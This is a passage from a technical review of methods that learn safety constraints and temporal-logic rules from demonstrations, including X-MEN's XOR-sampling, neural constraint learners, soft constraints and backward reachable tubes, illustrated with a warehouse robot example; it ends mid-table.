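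In a two-state test, the agent tried at every step to reach a good state, with a 1% chance of success each time. When the score used only the states the agent reached, 18 of 20 runs returned "always false", a formula nothing can satisfy. When it used the agent's actions, all 20 runs found the correct formula, "always good". In a larger test with a cleaning robot, the search never recovered the formula that had generated the behaviour. Instead, it found "the room is always clean", a shorter formula that produces the same demonstrations. This test had only 77 states, but scoring by actions took about nine hours. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that ordinary rewards could represent both tasks, so the experiments did not test whether the method can learn a rule that needs memory.

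*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) restricts the search much more. Its formulas combine conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the agent must complete, and pairs of subtasks that it must complete in a given order. Someone has to supply the basic conditions and subtasks in advance. With one subtask for each place in the warehouse, this template cannot express Rule 1. "D before A" comes closest, but it requires a visit to D and so would forbid AC.

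Their likelihood doesn't use a model of the environment. Each extra clause that a demonstration satisfies doubles its likelihood, however easy the clause is to satisfy. A ban on a corner that nobody would visit therefore counts as much as a ban on the shortest route. The penalty for a violation is large enough to cancel the support of four demonstrations.

In their real-world test, six people set a dinner table with up to eight pieces while keeping their wrists away from a centrepiece. The large plate had to go down before the small one, and the small plate before the bowl. With a prior that favoured separate chains of subtasks, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With a prior that favoured longer chains, the best formula from all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to go down before the spoon. This order was only a common habit, but the method inferred it as a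 rule because only four demonstrations had broken it.

### A rule as a goal and a rule as a limit

In these models, satisfying the specification is the agent's only goal, so the agent has no reason to prefer one satisfying trajectory to another. A constraint instead limits how an agent pursues some other goal. Rule 1 would be a poor goal on its own because the warehouse robot could satisfy it by never leaving the dock.

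The difference also changes what counts as evidence. Suppose the robot earns $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, more for exiting at C than at D. With no rule, the maximum entropy model now gives AC and BC a probability of 45% each, and AD and BD 5% each. If the expert obeys Rule 1, AC and BC rise to about 47% each, and BD stays near 5%.

A learner that compares these runs with random actions finds a gain of 0.29 for Rule 1 but 0.49 for the rule "pass C", so it wrongly treats the expert's preference for C as a rule. A constraint learner that knows the reward compares the runs with what an unconstrained expert would do. Any BD run rules out "pass C" as a hard constraint. Rule 1 gains only $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$ per demonstration, because the reward already explains most of the absence of AD, but 100 demonstrations still favour Rule 1 over no rule by a factor of about 170.

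The two views can be combined by adding the reward for satisfying the rule, $\theta$, to the reward for the task, $R(\tau)$. A trajectory's weight is then $e^{R(\tau)+\theta}$ if it satisfies the rule and $e^{R(\tau)}$ if it does not. As $\theta$ grows without limit, the rule becomes a hard constraint. In the specification models, $R$ is zero.

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) separates the rule from the objective. The expert minimises an objective, such as path length, while satisfying an unknown formula. This extends the argument from Chou's 2018 work that any trajectory with a lower objective value than the expert's must be unsafe. If the robot passes up AD, which has a lower objective value, but sometimes takes BD, the formula has to involve the route and not just D.

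The algorithm proposes the shortest formula that fits the demonstrations, then looks for a lower-cost trajectory that also satisfies it. If it finds one, the formula is too weak, and the trajectory becomes a negative example for the next round. Because experts are imperfect, the user sets a tolerance $\delta$, and a trajectory counts only if its cost is less than $1/(1+\delta)$ times the demonstration's cost. Chou, Ozay and Berenson prove that this procedure returns a shortest consistent formula if one exists in the chosen grammar. The proof assumes that the low-level movements are locally optimal and that the search always finds a lower-cost trajectory if one exists. For complex robots, they use a faster search that can miss some.

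This method assumes that demonstrations are near-optimal instead of comparing them with random actions, so it can infer a rule only where breaking it would have improved performance on the task. If all four warehouse trajectories score equally on the task objective, the method learns nothing about Rule 1, however many runs it sees. The same problem arose in a simulation in which a robot had to fetch a mug, go to a coffee machine and then go to a goal. On one map, the shortest route visited the coffee machine before the goal anyway, so the algorithm didn't learn that this order was required. A demonstration on a second map, where the robot had to double back to keep to the order, supplied the missing evidence.

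In a harder test, a simulated seven-joint arm had to fill a cup, grasp it and deliver it without tilting it. The method recovered the formula from two human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, in three rounds of about 30 minutes each. With $\delta = 0.7$, a trajectory counted as evidence only if its cost was less than 59% of a demonstration's, so the rule must have prevented large shortcuts.

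## 2022: learning a reward under known combinatorial constraints

In X-MEN, Ding and Xue's method, an engineer supplies known constraints on whole trajectories, and every demonstration satisfies them. The learner uses the demonstrations to infer only the reward, which represents what the expert wants within those constraints.

*Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* (2017) had already studied this setting, combining demonstrations with a temporal-logic formula from the designer. In one task, a robot had to reach a yellow cell after passing through two green ones, without touching a red one. X-MEN's use of XOR-sampling is new.

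### The model and its gradient

X-MEN adds two factors to the maximum entropy model:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\, e^{R(\tau)}\, D(\tau)\, I_C(\tau), \qquad R(\tau) = \theta \cdot f(\tau).$$

$D(\tau)$ is the probability of the transitions along the trajectory, and $I_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise. The vector $f(\tau)$ holds the trajectory's features, and $\theta$ holds the weights to learn.

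Let $\bar f$ be the average features of the demonstrations. Their average log-likelihood is

$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \bar f - \log Z(\theta) + \text{constant}.$$

Differentiating $\log Z$ gives the model's own average features:

$$\nabla \log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_\tau f(\tau)\, e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)} D(\tau)\, I_C(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_P[f].$$

The gradient is therefore the demonstrated features minus the expected ones:

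$$\nabla L(\theta) = \bar f - \mathbb{E}_P[f].$$

The learner moves $\theta$ in this direction to increase the likelihood. (Ding and Xue's signs vary between formulas because they sometimes maximise the log-likelihood and sometimes minimise its negative.) $L$ is concave, so the learner can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

Suppose the warehouse robot must obey Rule 1, and the expert passes C in 75% of its runs. Let $\theta$ be the extra reward for passing C. AC and BC then have weight $e^\theta$ and BD has weight 1, so the model passes C with probability $2e^\theta/(2e^\theta+1)$. This is 2/3 at $\theta = 0$, and matching the expert's 75% requires $e^\theta = 1.5$, or $\theta = 0.41$. A learner that isn't given Rule 1 also counts AD as possible, and gets $\theta = 1.10$. Its estimate attributes part of the rule's effect to a preference for C, and it still takes AD in an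 eighth of its runs.

The difficult part is $\mathbb{E}_P[f]$, an average over all permitted trajectories. It is intractable to compute exactly for some rules, so a learner may have to estimate it from samples. A common approach, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), starts with one trajectory and makes small random changes to it. Hard constraints can block those changes. Under Rule 2, for example, a sampler that changes one choice at a time cannot get from AC to BD, because both intermediate trajectories are forbidden. *Embed and Project* (Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, 2013) reports this problem in sampling execution traces for software testing. A standard MCMC method often failed to find any valid trace, and when it did find one, it got stuck on it.

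### Sampling with random parity constraints

X-MEN instead uses XOR-sampling, which Ermon and colleagues proposed. It relies on an *NP oracle*, an idealised device that finds a solution to any problem in NP or determines that none exists. In practice, Ding and Xue use CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program. Such solvers can take exponential time but are often fast.

An oracle finds permitted trajectories but may return the same one every time, so calling it repeatedly does not sample them. XOR-sampling therefore removes most of the candidates at random before calling the oracle. When all permitted trajectories have equal weight, the method works as follows.

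1. Write each trajectory as a string of bits. For the robot, let the first bit be 1 for A and 0 for B, and the second 1 for C and 0 for D. Under Rule 1, the permitted strings are 11 (AC), 01 (BC) and 00 (BD).
2. Toss a coin for each bit to decide whether to include it in a subset. Toss another coin to decide whether the sum of the subset must be odd or even. This is a *parity constraint*, also called an XOR constraint, and any given trajectory satisfies it with probability 1/2.
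3. Add more parity constraints until few candidates remain. On average, $k$ constraints leave one candidate in $2^k$.
4. Use the oracle to find the survivors and return one of them. If there are none or too many, try again with new parity constraints.

One parity constraint is enough for the robot, and there are eight equally likely ones.

| Bits in the subset | Survivors if the sum must be odd | Survivors if the sum must be even |
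|---|---|---|
| None | None | AC, BC, BD |
| First | AC | BC, BD |
| Second | AC, BC | BD |
| Both | BC | AC, BD |

Each of the three trajectories is the only one left in exactly one of the eight cases. A sampler that returns a trajectory only in those cases therefore picks all three equally often, although it fails in five of eight attempts.

In larger problems, the number of survivors varies. The full algorithm first finds by trial how many constraints usually leave fewer than $P$ survivors, then adds $\alpha$ more. The attempt fails if there are no survivors or if there are $P$ or more. Otherwise, the algorithm draws a random number from 1 to $P-1$ and returns the survivor with that number, if there is one. Each survivor is then equally likely to be selected, however many others there are.

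Unequal weights require copies. If AC and BC have weight 2 and BD has weight 1, the sampler can make two copies of AC, two of BC and one of BD, and draw uniformly from the five. Since most weights are not in such convenient ratios, the algorithm first rounds them down to a ladder of values, each smaller than the last by a factor of

$$r = \frac{2^b}{2^b - 1}.$$

The setting $b$ controls how fine the ladder is. The factor is 2 for $b=1$ and 4/3 for $b=2$. Extra bits in each string encode the copies.

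Apart from trajectories of negligible weight, the result is a sampler whose probabilities $P'(\tau)$ are correct to within a constant factor $\delta$:

$$\frac{1}{\delta}P(\tau) \le P'(\tau) \le \delta P(\tau).$$

Users can bring $\delta$ as close to 1 as they like, but a finer ladder enlarges the space the solver must search. Ermon and colleagues also note that the chance of success falls exponentially as $\alpha$ increases.

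### The algorithm and its convergence bound

In each of $K$ iterations, X-MEN draws $M_2$ permitted trajectories from the current model, repeating any failed attempts. It also draws $M_1$ demonstrations at random, subtracts the average features of the model's trajectories from those of the demonstrations, and adds the difference, multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$, to $\theta$. The output $\bar\theta$ is the average of $\theta$ over all iterations.

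With the signs arranged for maximising $L$, the main theorem of Ding and Xue is

$$\text{OPT} - \mathbb{E}[L(\bar\theta)] \le \frac{\delta\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2}{2\eta K} + \frac{\eta\sigma_1^2}{\delta M_1} + \frac{\eta\sigma_2^2}{\delta M_2} + 2(\delta^2-1)(G+E)B + 2\eta(\delta^3-\delta)(G+E)^2.$$

OPT is the highest possible value of $L$, which the weights $\theta^*$ achieve, and $\theta_0$ is the starting point. The bounds $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ limit the variance of the features in the demonstrations and in the model, $E$ and $G$ limit the size of their averages, and $B$ limits how far $\theta$ strays from $\theta^*$. (The published inequality has OPT and $L$ the other way round, which makes it trivially true.)

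Ding and Xue call this convergence linear. In optimisation, linear convergence usually means that each iteration shrinks the error by a constant factor. If the error halves each time, ten iterations reduce it to about a thousandth. X-MEN's guarantee is much weaker. Only the term with $K$ shrinks with more iterations, and reducing it to a thousandth takes a thousand times as many. Reducing the terms with $M_1$ and $M_2$ requires larger samples or a lower learning rate. The term with $B$ shrinks only if the sampler becomes more accurate.

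In the robot example, an inaccurate sampler can lead the learner to the wrong $\theta$. Suppose the sampler is perfect except for rounding with $b=1$. While $e^\theta$ is below 2, the weights of all three permitted trajectories round to the same value, so 2/3 of the sampled trajectories pass C. This is less than the expert's 75%, so $\theta$ rises. Once $e^\theta$ reaches 2, 80% of the samples pass C and $\theta$ falls. The correct value is 0.41, but $\theta$ settles near 0.69, or near 0.58 with $b=2$, however many iterations are run.

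The bound can also be so loose that an untrained learner satisfies it. In the same example, a learner with $\theta = 0$ is only 0.016 below the highest possible $L$, while the term with $B$ is about 0.26 even with $\delta = 1.1$.

Ding and Xue's preprint gave a bound without the last two terms. Its proof assumed that the estimated gradient is within a constant factor of the true one, which would make the estimate zero at the optimum. XOR-sampling doesn't guarantee this, because near the optimum the gradient is the difference between two almost equal averages, and a 10% error in one of them can be larger than that difference.

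The settings in the experiments raise another problem. X-MEN takes them from Ding, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *XOR-CD*, an earlier method for learning to generate structures under constraints. Ding and colleagues say that they copied the settings of Ermon and colleagues to ensure $\delta = \sqrt2$. But the theorem requires

$$\eta \le \frac{2-\delta^2}{\sigma_2^2\,\delta},$$

which is zero when $\delta = \sqrt2$, so the learner could not learn at all.

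The settings do not guarantee a factor of $\sqrt2$ either. Ermon and colleagues report in full the settings $P=4$, $\alpha=1$ and $b=1$ or 2. Their analysis of the rounding allows an error factor of $r^2$, which is 4 for $b=1$ and about 1.8 for $b=2$. Their theorem also requires $\alpha$ to be above 1.39 when $P=4$. With $b=3$ and $\alpha=7$, it would guarantee a factor below $\sqrt2$, but the guaranteed chance of success would be only about 1 in 500 per attempt. X-MEN's convergence theorem therefore does not cover its experiments if they used the reported settings.

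The guarantee that every sample is valid doesn't depend on $\delta$. The solver receives the constraints directly and returns only trajectories that satisfy them.

The preprint puts the number of oracle calls at

$$O\!\left(K\,|S||A|\,\ln\frac{|S||A|}{\gamma} + K M_2\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the permitted chance of failure. The encoding has one bit for each state-action pair, and *flow constraints* make the chosen pairs join up into a route. The first sample in each iteration is expensive because the algorithm must find out how many parity constraints to add. Later samples reuse that number, and the proof counts one call for each. The published count has an extra factor that grows as $\delta$ approaches 1.

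A 9×9 grid with three moves has 243 state-action pairs. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the expression for the first sample gives about 1,900 calls per iteration, up to a constant factor, and each call may take exponential time. One bit per pair also can't record that a trajectory used the same pair twice, so if trajectories can contain loops, the encoding needs separate bits for each time step.

### Random transitions

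The preprint and the published paper handle random transitions differently, and both ways cause trouble.

The preprint takes $D(\tau)$ as known. It samples permitted trajectories in proportion to $e^{R(\tau)}$ alone and corrects for $D$ afterwards, using two independent sets of samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \approx \frac{\sum_{\tau \in \text{set 1}} D(\tau) f(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau \in \text{set 2}} D(\tau)}.$$

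Ding and Xue state that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. This is false in general, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose two trajectories are equally likely to be sampled, one with $D=1$ and the other with $D=0.1$, and both have a feature value of 1. The estimate should be 1, but with one sample in each set it averages $0.55 \times 5.5$, or about 3. With 16 samples in each set, it is still about 5% too high on average. When transitions are deterministic, $D$ is 1 for every feasible trajectory, so the ratio becomes an ordinary average and the bias disappears.

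The published version treats $D$ as unknown. It writes $D(\tau)$ as $e^{d(\tau)}$ and learns $R(\tau) + d(\tau)$ as a single quantity. This removes the ratio, but the demonstrations then determine only the sum. If wind often blows the expert to the left, the learned reward may favor going left, and this mistake would carry over to a place without wind.

Neither version accounts for the fact that an agent chooses its actions but not their outcomes. Suppose the floor at M is slippery, and a robot that turns towards C ends up at D one time in ten. X-MEN discards every sample of AD, so all of its generated trajectories obey Rule 1. But a real robot that goes through A and then turns towards C will break the rule one time in ten. The robot would have to avoid A to be certain of obeying the rule. The claim that X-MEN's agent never violates a constraint therefore holds only when transitions are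 deterministic, as they are in both of the paper's experiments.

### A grid with symbols and a floor with obstacles

The first experiment uses a 9×9 grid. The agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, and can move up, right or diagonally up and right. The reward favours short routes. Symbols on the grid mark the constraints:

- The agent must pass the triangle before any other symbol.
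- It must pass exactly one square and exactly one circle.
- It must never pass a cross.

All the demonstrations obey these rules, and 70% follow an upper route while 30% follow a lower one. Ding and Xue compare X-MEN with the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, with a variant called relative entropy IRL that does not need the transition probabilities, and with the constraint inference method of Scobee and Sastry. All of X-MEN's trajectories were valid, compared with at most 50% for the other methods. Giving the other methods more demonstrations (up to 100) or more training time (up to four hours) hardly narrowed the gap.

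This comparison mainly reflects which methods had the rules. X-MEN received all of them, the two reward learners received none, and Scobee and Sastry's method had to infer what it could from the demonstrations. A user who knows the rules could also run a reward learner and discard any invalid trajectories. If half of the trajectories are valid, this takes an average of two draws for each valid one.

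Ding and Xue say that Scobee and Sastry's method learns where the agent must not go but has difficulty learning where it must go. On this grid, however, a list of forbidden state-action pairs can force the agent through the triangle. The agent never moves down or left, so it is enough to forbid every cell that is not on a route through the triangle, along with the two diagonal moves that bypass the triangle. Scobee and Sastry's standard candidate constraints can forbid those cells but not those two moves alone, because each candidate forbids either a whole cell or one kind of move everywhere.

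To check whether X-MEN had learned the expert's preferences, Ding and Xue measured how far the split between upper and lower routes was from 70/30. X-MEN's KL divergence was 0.005, while the other methods' ranged from 0.033 to 0.251. Even a perfect sampler would average about 0.005 over 100 trajectories by chance, so X-MEN's result is as good as this test can show. But the test only compares upper routes with lower ones, so it doesn't measure whether X-MEN chose among the various upper routes as the expert did.

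In the second experiment, ten volunteers walked across a floor divided into cells one foot square. They had to avoid obstacles, go through a choke point, and never take the same action more than three times in a row. After four hours of training, all ten trajectories that X-MEN generated obeyed these rules. The trajectories went up before passing between two obstacles, because any other approach would have repeated an action too many times in a row.

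Ding and Xue add that these paths, like the volunteers', were the shortest. But the only moves were up and right, so every route from start to goal had the same number of steps. The experiment shows that the solver enforced the rules, but it gives little evidence about whether X-MEN learned a reward.

### The exact alternative

The objection that Ding and Xue raise to dynamic programming is that it has no knowledge of the constraints, but an automaton can supply that knowledge. For the grid, it needs five memory values, leaving out "broken":

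- not yet at the triangle
- past the triangle, with no square or circle
- past the triangle and a square
- past the triangle and a circle
- past the triangle, a square and a circle

With 81 cells, the product model has at most 405 states. Each state has at most three moves, and every move leads up or right, so one backward sweep of at most 1,215 updates gives $Z$ exactly. A forward sweep then gives $\mathbb{E}_P[f]$. Without constraints, the grid has only 265,729 routes between the two corners, so a computer could list them all.

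The walking task is just as easy. The automaton must store the last move and how many times in a row the agent has made it. Together these have six possible values once the agent has started. The choke point needs no memory, because when there are no diagonal moves, it is enough to forbid every cell that is not on any route through the choke point.

Exact computation would remove the sampler's bias and noise from the gradient and produce only valid trajectories, each with the correct probability. *Exact Sampling for Regular and Markov Constraints With Belief Propagation* (Papadopoulos, Pachet and colleagues, 2015) had already shown how to combine a Markov model with a finite automaton to sample exactly under rules the automaton can check. *Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation* (2026) uses a similar combination for models that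 use a varying length of history.

For random transitions, a product model also works with maximum causal entropy, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia had pointed out three years before X-MEN.

### Where XOR-sampling could earn its cost

XOR-sampling is better suited to rules that no small automaton can check. Ding and colleagues tested it on delivery routes that must visit each of five to ten locations exactly once. All the routes it generated were valid, compared with at most 40% for an MCMC-based learner and a generative adversarial network (a neural network trained to produce realistic examples). They also tested it on 5×5 planting plans in which each crop must appear once in every row and column (a Latin square). All of its plans were valid, compared with at most 20% for the other two methods.

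Even these problems are small enough for exact methods. Ten locations give 10,240 combinations of a set of visited locations and a current location, and there are only 161,280 Latin squares of size 5×5. With 40 locations, the number of combinations rises to about 44 trillion. At that size, a solver may still be able to find individual routes, and sampling would be worth its overhead.

The overhead is considerable. Ding and colleagues took 1 minute 50 seconds to draw 100 samples from a synthetic model with 31 binary variables. But performance depends heavily on the problem and the solver. Ermon and colleagues took from 35 seconds to almost half an hour to draw 1,000 samples from software-testing problems with hundreds of variables. Their estimates were accurate on these problems, where MCMC had failed.

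Rivaud and Pachet (2017), in *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints*, identify two other kinds of rule for which sampling is #P-complete in general. One requires certain pairs of steps to be equal, so that a patrol robot, for example, must be in the same place at steps 3 and 17. The other requires the sequence to follow a grammar, which can describe nested patterns such as a robot unloading containers in the reverse of the order it loaded them. Both kinds have tractable special cases, so it is worth looking for an exact method before turning to an NP solver.

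*Learning Markov Random Fields for Combinatorial Structures* (2022) uses a different sampler, based on the Lovász Local Lemma. By this theorem, many bad events can be avoided at once if each is unlikely enough and depends on only a few of the others. The sampler suits problems with many small constraints better than problems with one rule that links every step of a long trajectory.

Inferring rules with parity constraints would require more accuracy than inferring rewards under known rules. A learner needs an estimate of $Z$ for each candidate rule, which it can get from the number of parity constraints needed to leave only a few survivors. But the likelihood of $N$ demonstrations contains $Z^{-N}$, so any error factor in $Z$ is raised to the $N$th power. For ten runs of the warehouse robot that obey both rules, the likelihood under Rule 2 is $(3/2)^{10} \approx 58$ times the likelihood under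 Rule 1. If each estimate of $Z$ could be wrong by a factor of $\sqrt2$ in either direction, the estimated ratio could be wrong by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, more than enough to rank Rule 1 first.

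## 2020 to 2026: learned cost functions that judge one step at a time

Scobee and Sastry's search scores each candidate constraint separately, which works on a grid but not for a robot whose state consists of 113 continuous numbers. From 2020 on, the main line of work on constraint inference replaced the list of candidates with a function learned from data. These functions became more flexible, but their input was still a single state or state-action pair.

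### A neural network in place of the list

In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which they posted in 2020 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2021, Malik and colleagues train a neural network $\zeta$ to give each state-action pair a feasibility between 0 and 1. The feasibility of a trajectory is the product over its steps:

$$\zeta(\tau) = \prod_t \zeta(s_t,a_t), \qquad P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}\,\zeta(\tau)}{Z}.$$

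A single step with a feasibility near zero makes the whole trajectory nearly impossible. The product takes the place of Scobee and Sastry's yes-or-no indicator, and because it varies smoothly, a computer can improve the network by following the gradient of the log-likelihood:

$$\nabla L = \text{average of } \nabla\log\zeta(\tau) \text{ over demonstrations} \;-\; \text{average of } \nabla\log\zeta(\tau) \text{ over the model's runs}.$$

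Suppose the network has one adjustable value for each place in the warehouse, and the expert never passes D. The gradient for $\log\zeta(D)$ is the share of demonstrations that pass D minus the share of the model's runs that do. At the start, this difference is $0 - 1/2$, so training lowers the feasibility of D until the model no longer goes there.

Training alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy to maximise reward while keeping its average infeasibility below a very small limit. The second compares the policy's runs with the demonstrations and updates the network. Because training a policy is slow, Malik and colleagues reuse old runs for several updates, weighting each step by the ratio of its new feasibility to its old one. They stop reusing the runs when the old policy differs too much from the one the new network implies. An extra term in the objective favours feasibilities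 near 1, to discourage unnecessary constraints.

They tested the method on two simulated robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, so the hidden rule forbade positions with $x < -3$. The method and a simpler imitation method, which adds $\log\zeta$ to the reward, both matched the expert. They then reused the ant's constraint to train two other robots, a point-shaped one and an ant with two disabled legs. Only the constraint from the full method let these robots reach expert-level rewards. The alternatives prevented all violations but also ruled out too much safe behaviour.

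Multiplying the steps' feasibilities doesn't make the feasibility of one step depend on another. Since $e^{R(\tau)}\zeta(\tau)$ is the exponential of the sum of $r + \log\zeta$ over the steps, a feasibility of 1/2 is equivalent to subtracting $\ln 2$ from that step's reward. If the warehouse expert obeys Rule 1 and takes AC, BC and BD equally often, the feasibilities that maximize the likelihood are 1/2 for A and D and 1 for B and C. The model then takes AD in 1/9 of its runs. If the expert obeys Rule 2, its visit frequencies match those of an unconstrained robot, so the gradient is zero from the start and training doesn't change the network.

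### Random outcomes and soft limits

Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their formula, like Scobee and Sastry's, holds only when transitions are deterministic. The maximum causal entropy model removes this restriction. The survey by Liu and colleagues credits McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) with applying the model to discrete states. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to continuous states and actions in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that their method converges when a table can hold all the states, and offer a practical version for larger problems.

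Even with the right model of chance, a hard constraint may be impossible to obey. Suppose a robot at the warehouse junction slides into D one time in ten when it turns towards C. It will end up at D in at least a tenth of its runs, whatever it does. A ban on D would leave it with no permitted policy, but a limit of 0.1 on its average number of visits to D would allow it to turn towards C every time.

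*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) infers limits of this kind. Its example is the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A robot that uses 2 units in half of its runs and 4 in the other half averages 3, so it meets the soft version but breaks the hard one. The soft version needs only a cost for each step, while the hard version requires the robot to keep track of the energy it has used so far.

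Their method fixes the limit $\beta$ in advance and learns the cost function $c$. This loses nothing, because doubling every cost and the limit gives the same constraint. Let $J^\pi(c)$ be the average total cost of policy $\pi$. The method repeats two steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest reward among those with $J^\pi(c) \le \beta$, and add it to a collection.
2. Choose the cost function that makes the cheapest policy in the collection as expensive as possible, while keeping the expert's average cost at or below $\beta$.

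Suppose D gives more reward than C on the slippery floor, but the expert always turns towards C, and $\beta = 0.1$. The first policy always goes to D. The expert ends up there in a tenth of its runs, so the cost of D can rise to 1 before the expert exceeds the limit. The next policy may visit D in at most a tenth of its runs, so it has to turn towards C every time, as the expert does.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that this procedure arrives at the expert's behaviour if no other policy gets the same reward. That assumption excludes experts that rely on memory, because some memoryless policy has the same visit frequencies and therefore the same reward. Their practical algorithm lacks the guarantee in any case, because it replaces the lowest-cost policy with a weighted mixture of all the policies so far, which is easier to compute.

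On four small tasks, the method of Gaurav and colleagues learned constraints with a mean squared error between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the older method of Malik and colleagues. But Gaurav and colleagues caution that the older method may have needed more careful tuning for each task. Their method can learn only one constraint function and has to retrain a policy in every round.

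### The rules in the standard benchmark

Early papers each built their own test tasks, which made results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) assembled a common set of five simulated robots and a highway simulator. The highway tasks use recordings of real traffic, split into 3,041 scenarios, in which the learner controls one car. Nobody knows exactly which constraints the recorded drivers obeyed, so the demonstrations come from artificial agents trained to obey a known rule.

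They also proposed VICRL, a method that learns a probability distribution over feasibilities for each state-action pair instead of a single feasibility. The distribution can represent uncertainty where the demonstrations provide little information. The table lists the rule in each task and how often the trained agents broke it in 100 test runs.

| Task | Rule | Runs with a violation, method of Malik and colleagues | Runs with a violation, VICRL |
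|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | $x \ge -3$ | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | $x \ge -3$ | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | $x \ge -0.015$ | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | $x \ge -3$ | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | $x \le 0.5$ | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | at most 40 m/s | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | at least 20 m to other cars | 41% | 31% |

Every rule compares one number in the current state with a fixed threshold. Liu and colleagues also tried the speed and distance rules together, but a single state is still enough to check both. It would also be enough to check a safe distance that grows with speed, as long as the state includes the speed. A rule such as "stop completely before entering the junction" would need more than one state, because a car in the junction could be in the same state whether or not it had stopped. Liu and colleagues present their location rules as a first step towards more complicated constraints.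 The violation rates show that even these simple rules were hard to learn.

### A broader definition, narrowly used

In their survey, Liu and colleagues define a trajectory-based constraint as a limit on an average cost, $\mathbb{E}[c(\tau)] \le \epsilon$. This definition would cover any kind of rule, because the cost can depend on the whole trajectory.

The benchmark uses the same definition, but its example of a trajectory cost is

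$$c(\tau) = 1 - \prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}\phi(s,a),$$

where $\phi$ is the feasibility of a single step. For one trajectory, $c(\tau) \le \epsilon$ is the same condition as

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} -\ln\phi(s,a) \;\le\; -\ln(1-\epsilon),$$

which is an additive budget with non-negative costs. With $\phi = 1/2$ at A and D, $\phi = 1$ elsewhere and $\epsilon = 1/2$, it would express Rule 1. It cannot express Rule 2, because no single budget can. And when the limit is close to zero, as in Malik and colleagues' experiments, every step must have a feasibility close to 1, so the constraint amounts to a list of forbidden pairs.

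Malik's method, Gaurav's method and the benchmark paper's method all learn a function of one step, then combine its values across steps with a fixed formula. The survey's overview table classifies 18 lines of work by framework, type of states and actions, whether transitions are random, how much of the environment the data cover and number of agents. It has no column for whether the constraint can link several steps.

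### Why a single state can capture the future but not the past

A per-step constraint can still prevent failures that would happen several steps later. Suppose a car is moving along a row of cells towards a wall. At each time step, it can reduce its speed by 1, and then it moves a number of cells equal to its speed. From a speed of 4, it moves at least 3, 2 and 1 cells before stopping, so it needs 6 free cells. With only 5, it will hit the wall on the third step even if it brakes every time. Forbidding "speed 4 with fewer than 6 free cells" prevents this crash, although the rule depends only on the current state.

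The *backward reachable tube* is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that an expert who must avoid failures has the same best policies as an expert who must avoid the whole tube, because any policy that enters the tube later fails. Demonstrations from one system therefore can't show which of the two sets the expert had to avoid.

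A second theorem identifies which set an ideal learner recovers. The learner compares how often an unconstrained agent and the expert visit each state:

$$\hat c(s) = \ln\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

This score is infinite at states the expert never visits. If the expert visits every state outside the tube, the states with infinite scores are exactly the tube. Real experts leave many safe states unvisited, although demonstrations of several tasks cover more safe states.

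The experiments used a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle despite disturbances. One version could change speed and direction much more sharply than the other. From about 200 tasks for each version, the learner recovered unsafe regions that resembled the tubes a separate solver computed, and the less agile car's region was larger. If the car approaching the wall could slow by 2 at a time, it would need only 2 free cells at speed 4, so a constraint learned from the car with weaker brakes would be far too cautious for it. The paper suggests learning constraints from several systems and keeping only the states that all of them avoid.

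The tube works as a per-step constraint because the current state determines which futures are possible, though not what happened earlier. If C is closed in the warehouse, a robot at A will break Rule 1 whatever it does next, so a ban on A expresses the rule exactly. If C is open, a robot at A can still obey by choosing C. Its mistake would come at M, but M is the same state for a robot that came through B, which may go either way.

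When an expert obeys Rule 1 and takes its three permitted trajectories equally often, the score $\hat c$ is $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$ at A and D, $\ln 0.75 = -0.29$ at B and C, and 0 at M. These are all finite, so the ideal learner forbids nothing. Adding "has passed A" to the state would make the score infinite at D for a robot that had passed A, because the expert never visits D after A.

### New methods in 2026

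Three methods from 2026 improve on earlier ones in different ways, but none of them infers a rule about the past.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, argue that multiplying feasibilities makes learners too cautious. One unfamiliar step can make an entire trajectory look infeasible, and so can many slightly doubtful ones. If each of 1,000 steps has a feasibility of 0.99, the feasibility of the trajectory is only 0.00004. Their method, SafeQIL, instead estimates how likely each state is to appear in the demonstrations, without inferring an explicit constraint. It builds this estimate into the *Q-value* of each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. In states that look unlike the demonstrations, the agent receives a penalty instead of the task reward. The method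 also discourages actions in these states from having higher Q-values than an action in a similar demonstrated state. An agent that strays can then still learn which actions lead back to familiar states.

They collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks with boundaries or obstacles. In the table, a lower cost means fewer or less serious safety violations.

| Task | Cost without constraints | Cost, SafeQIL | Cost, VICRL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, VICRL |
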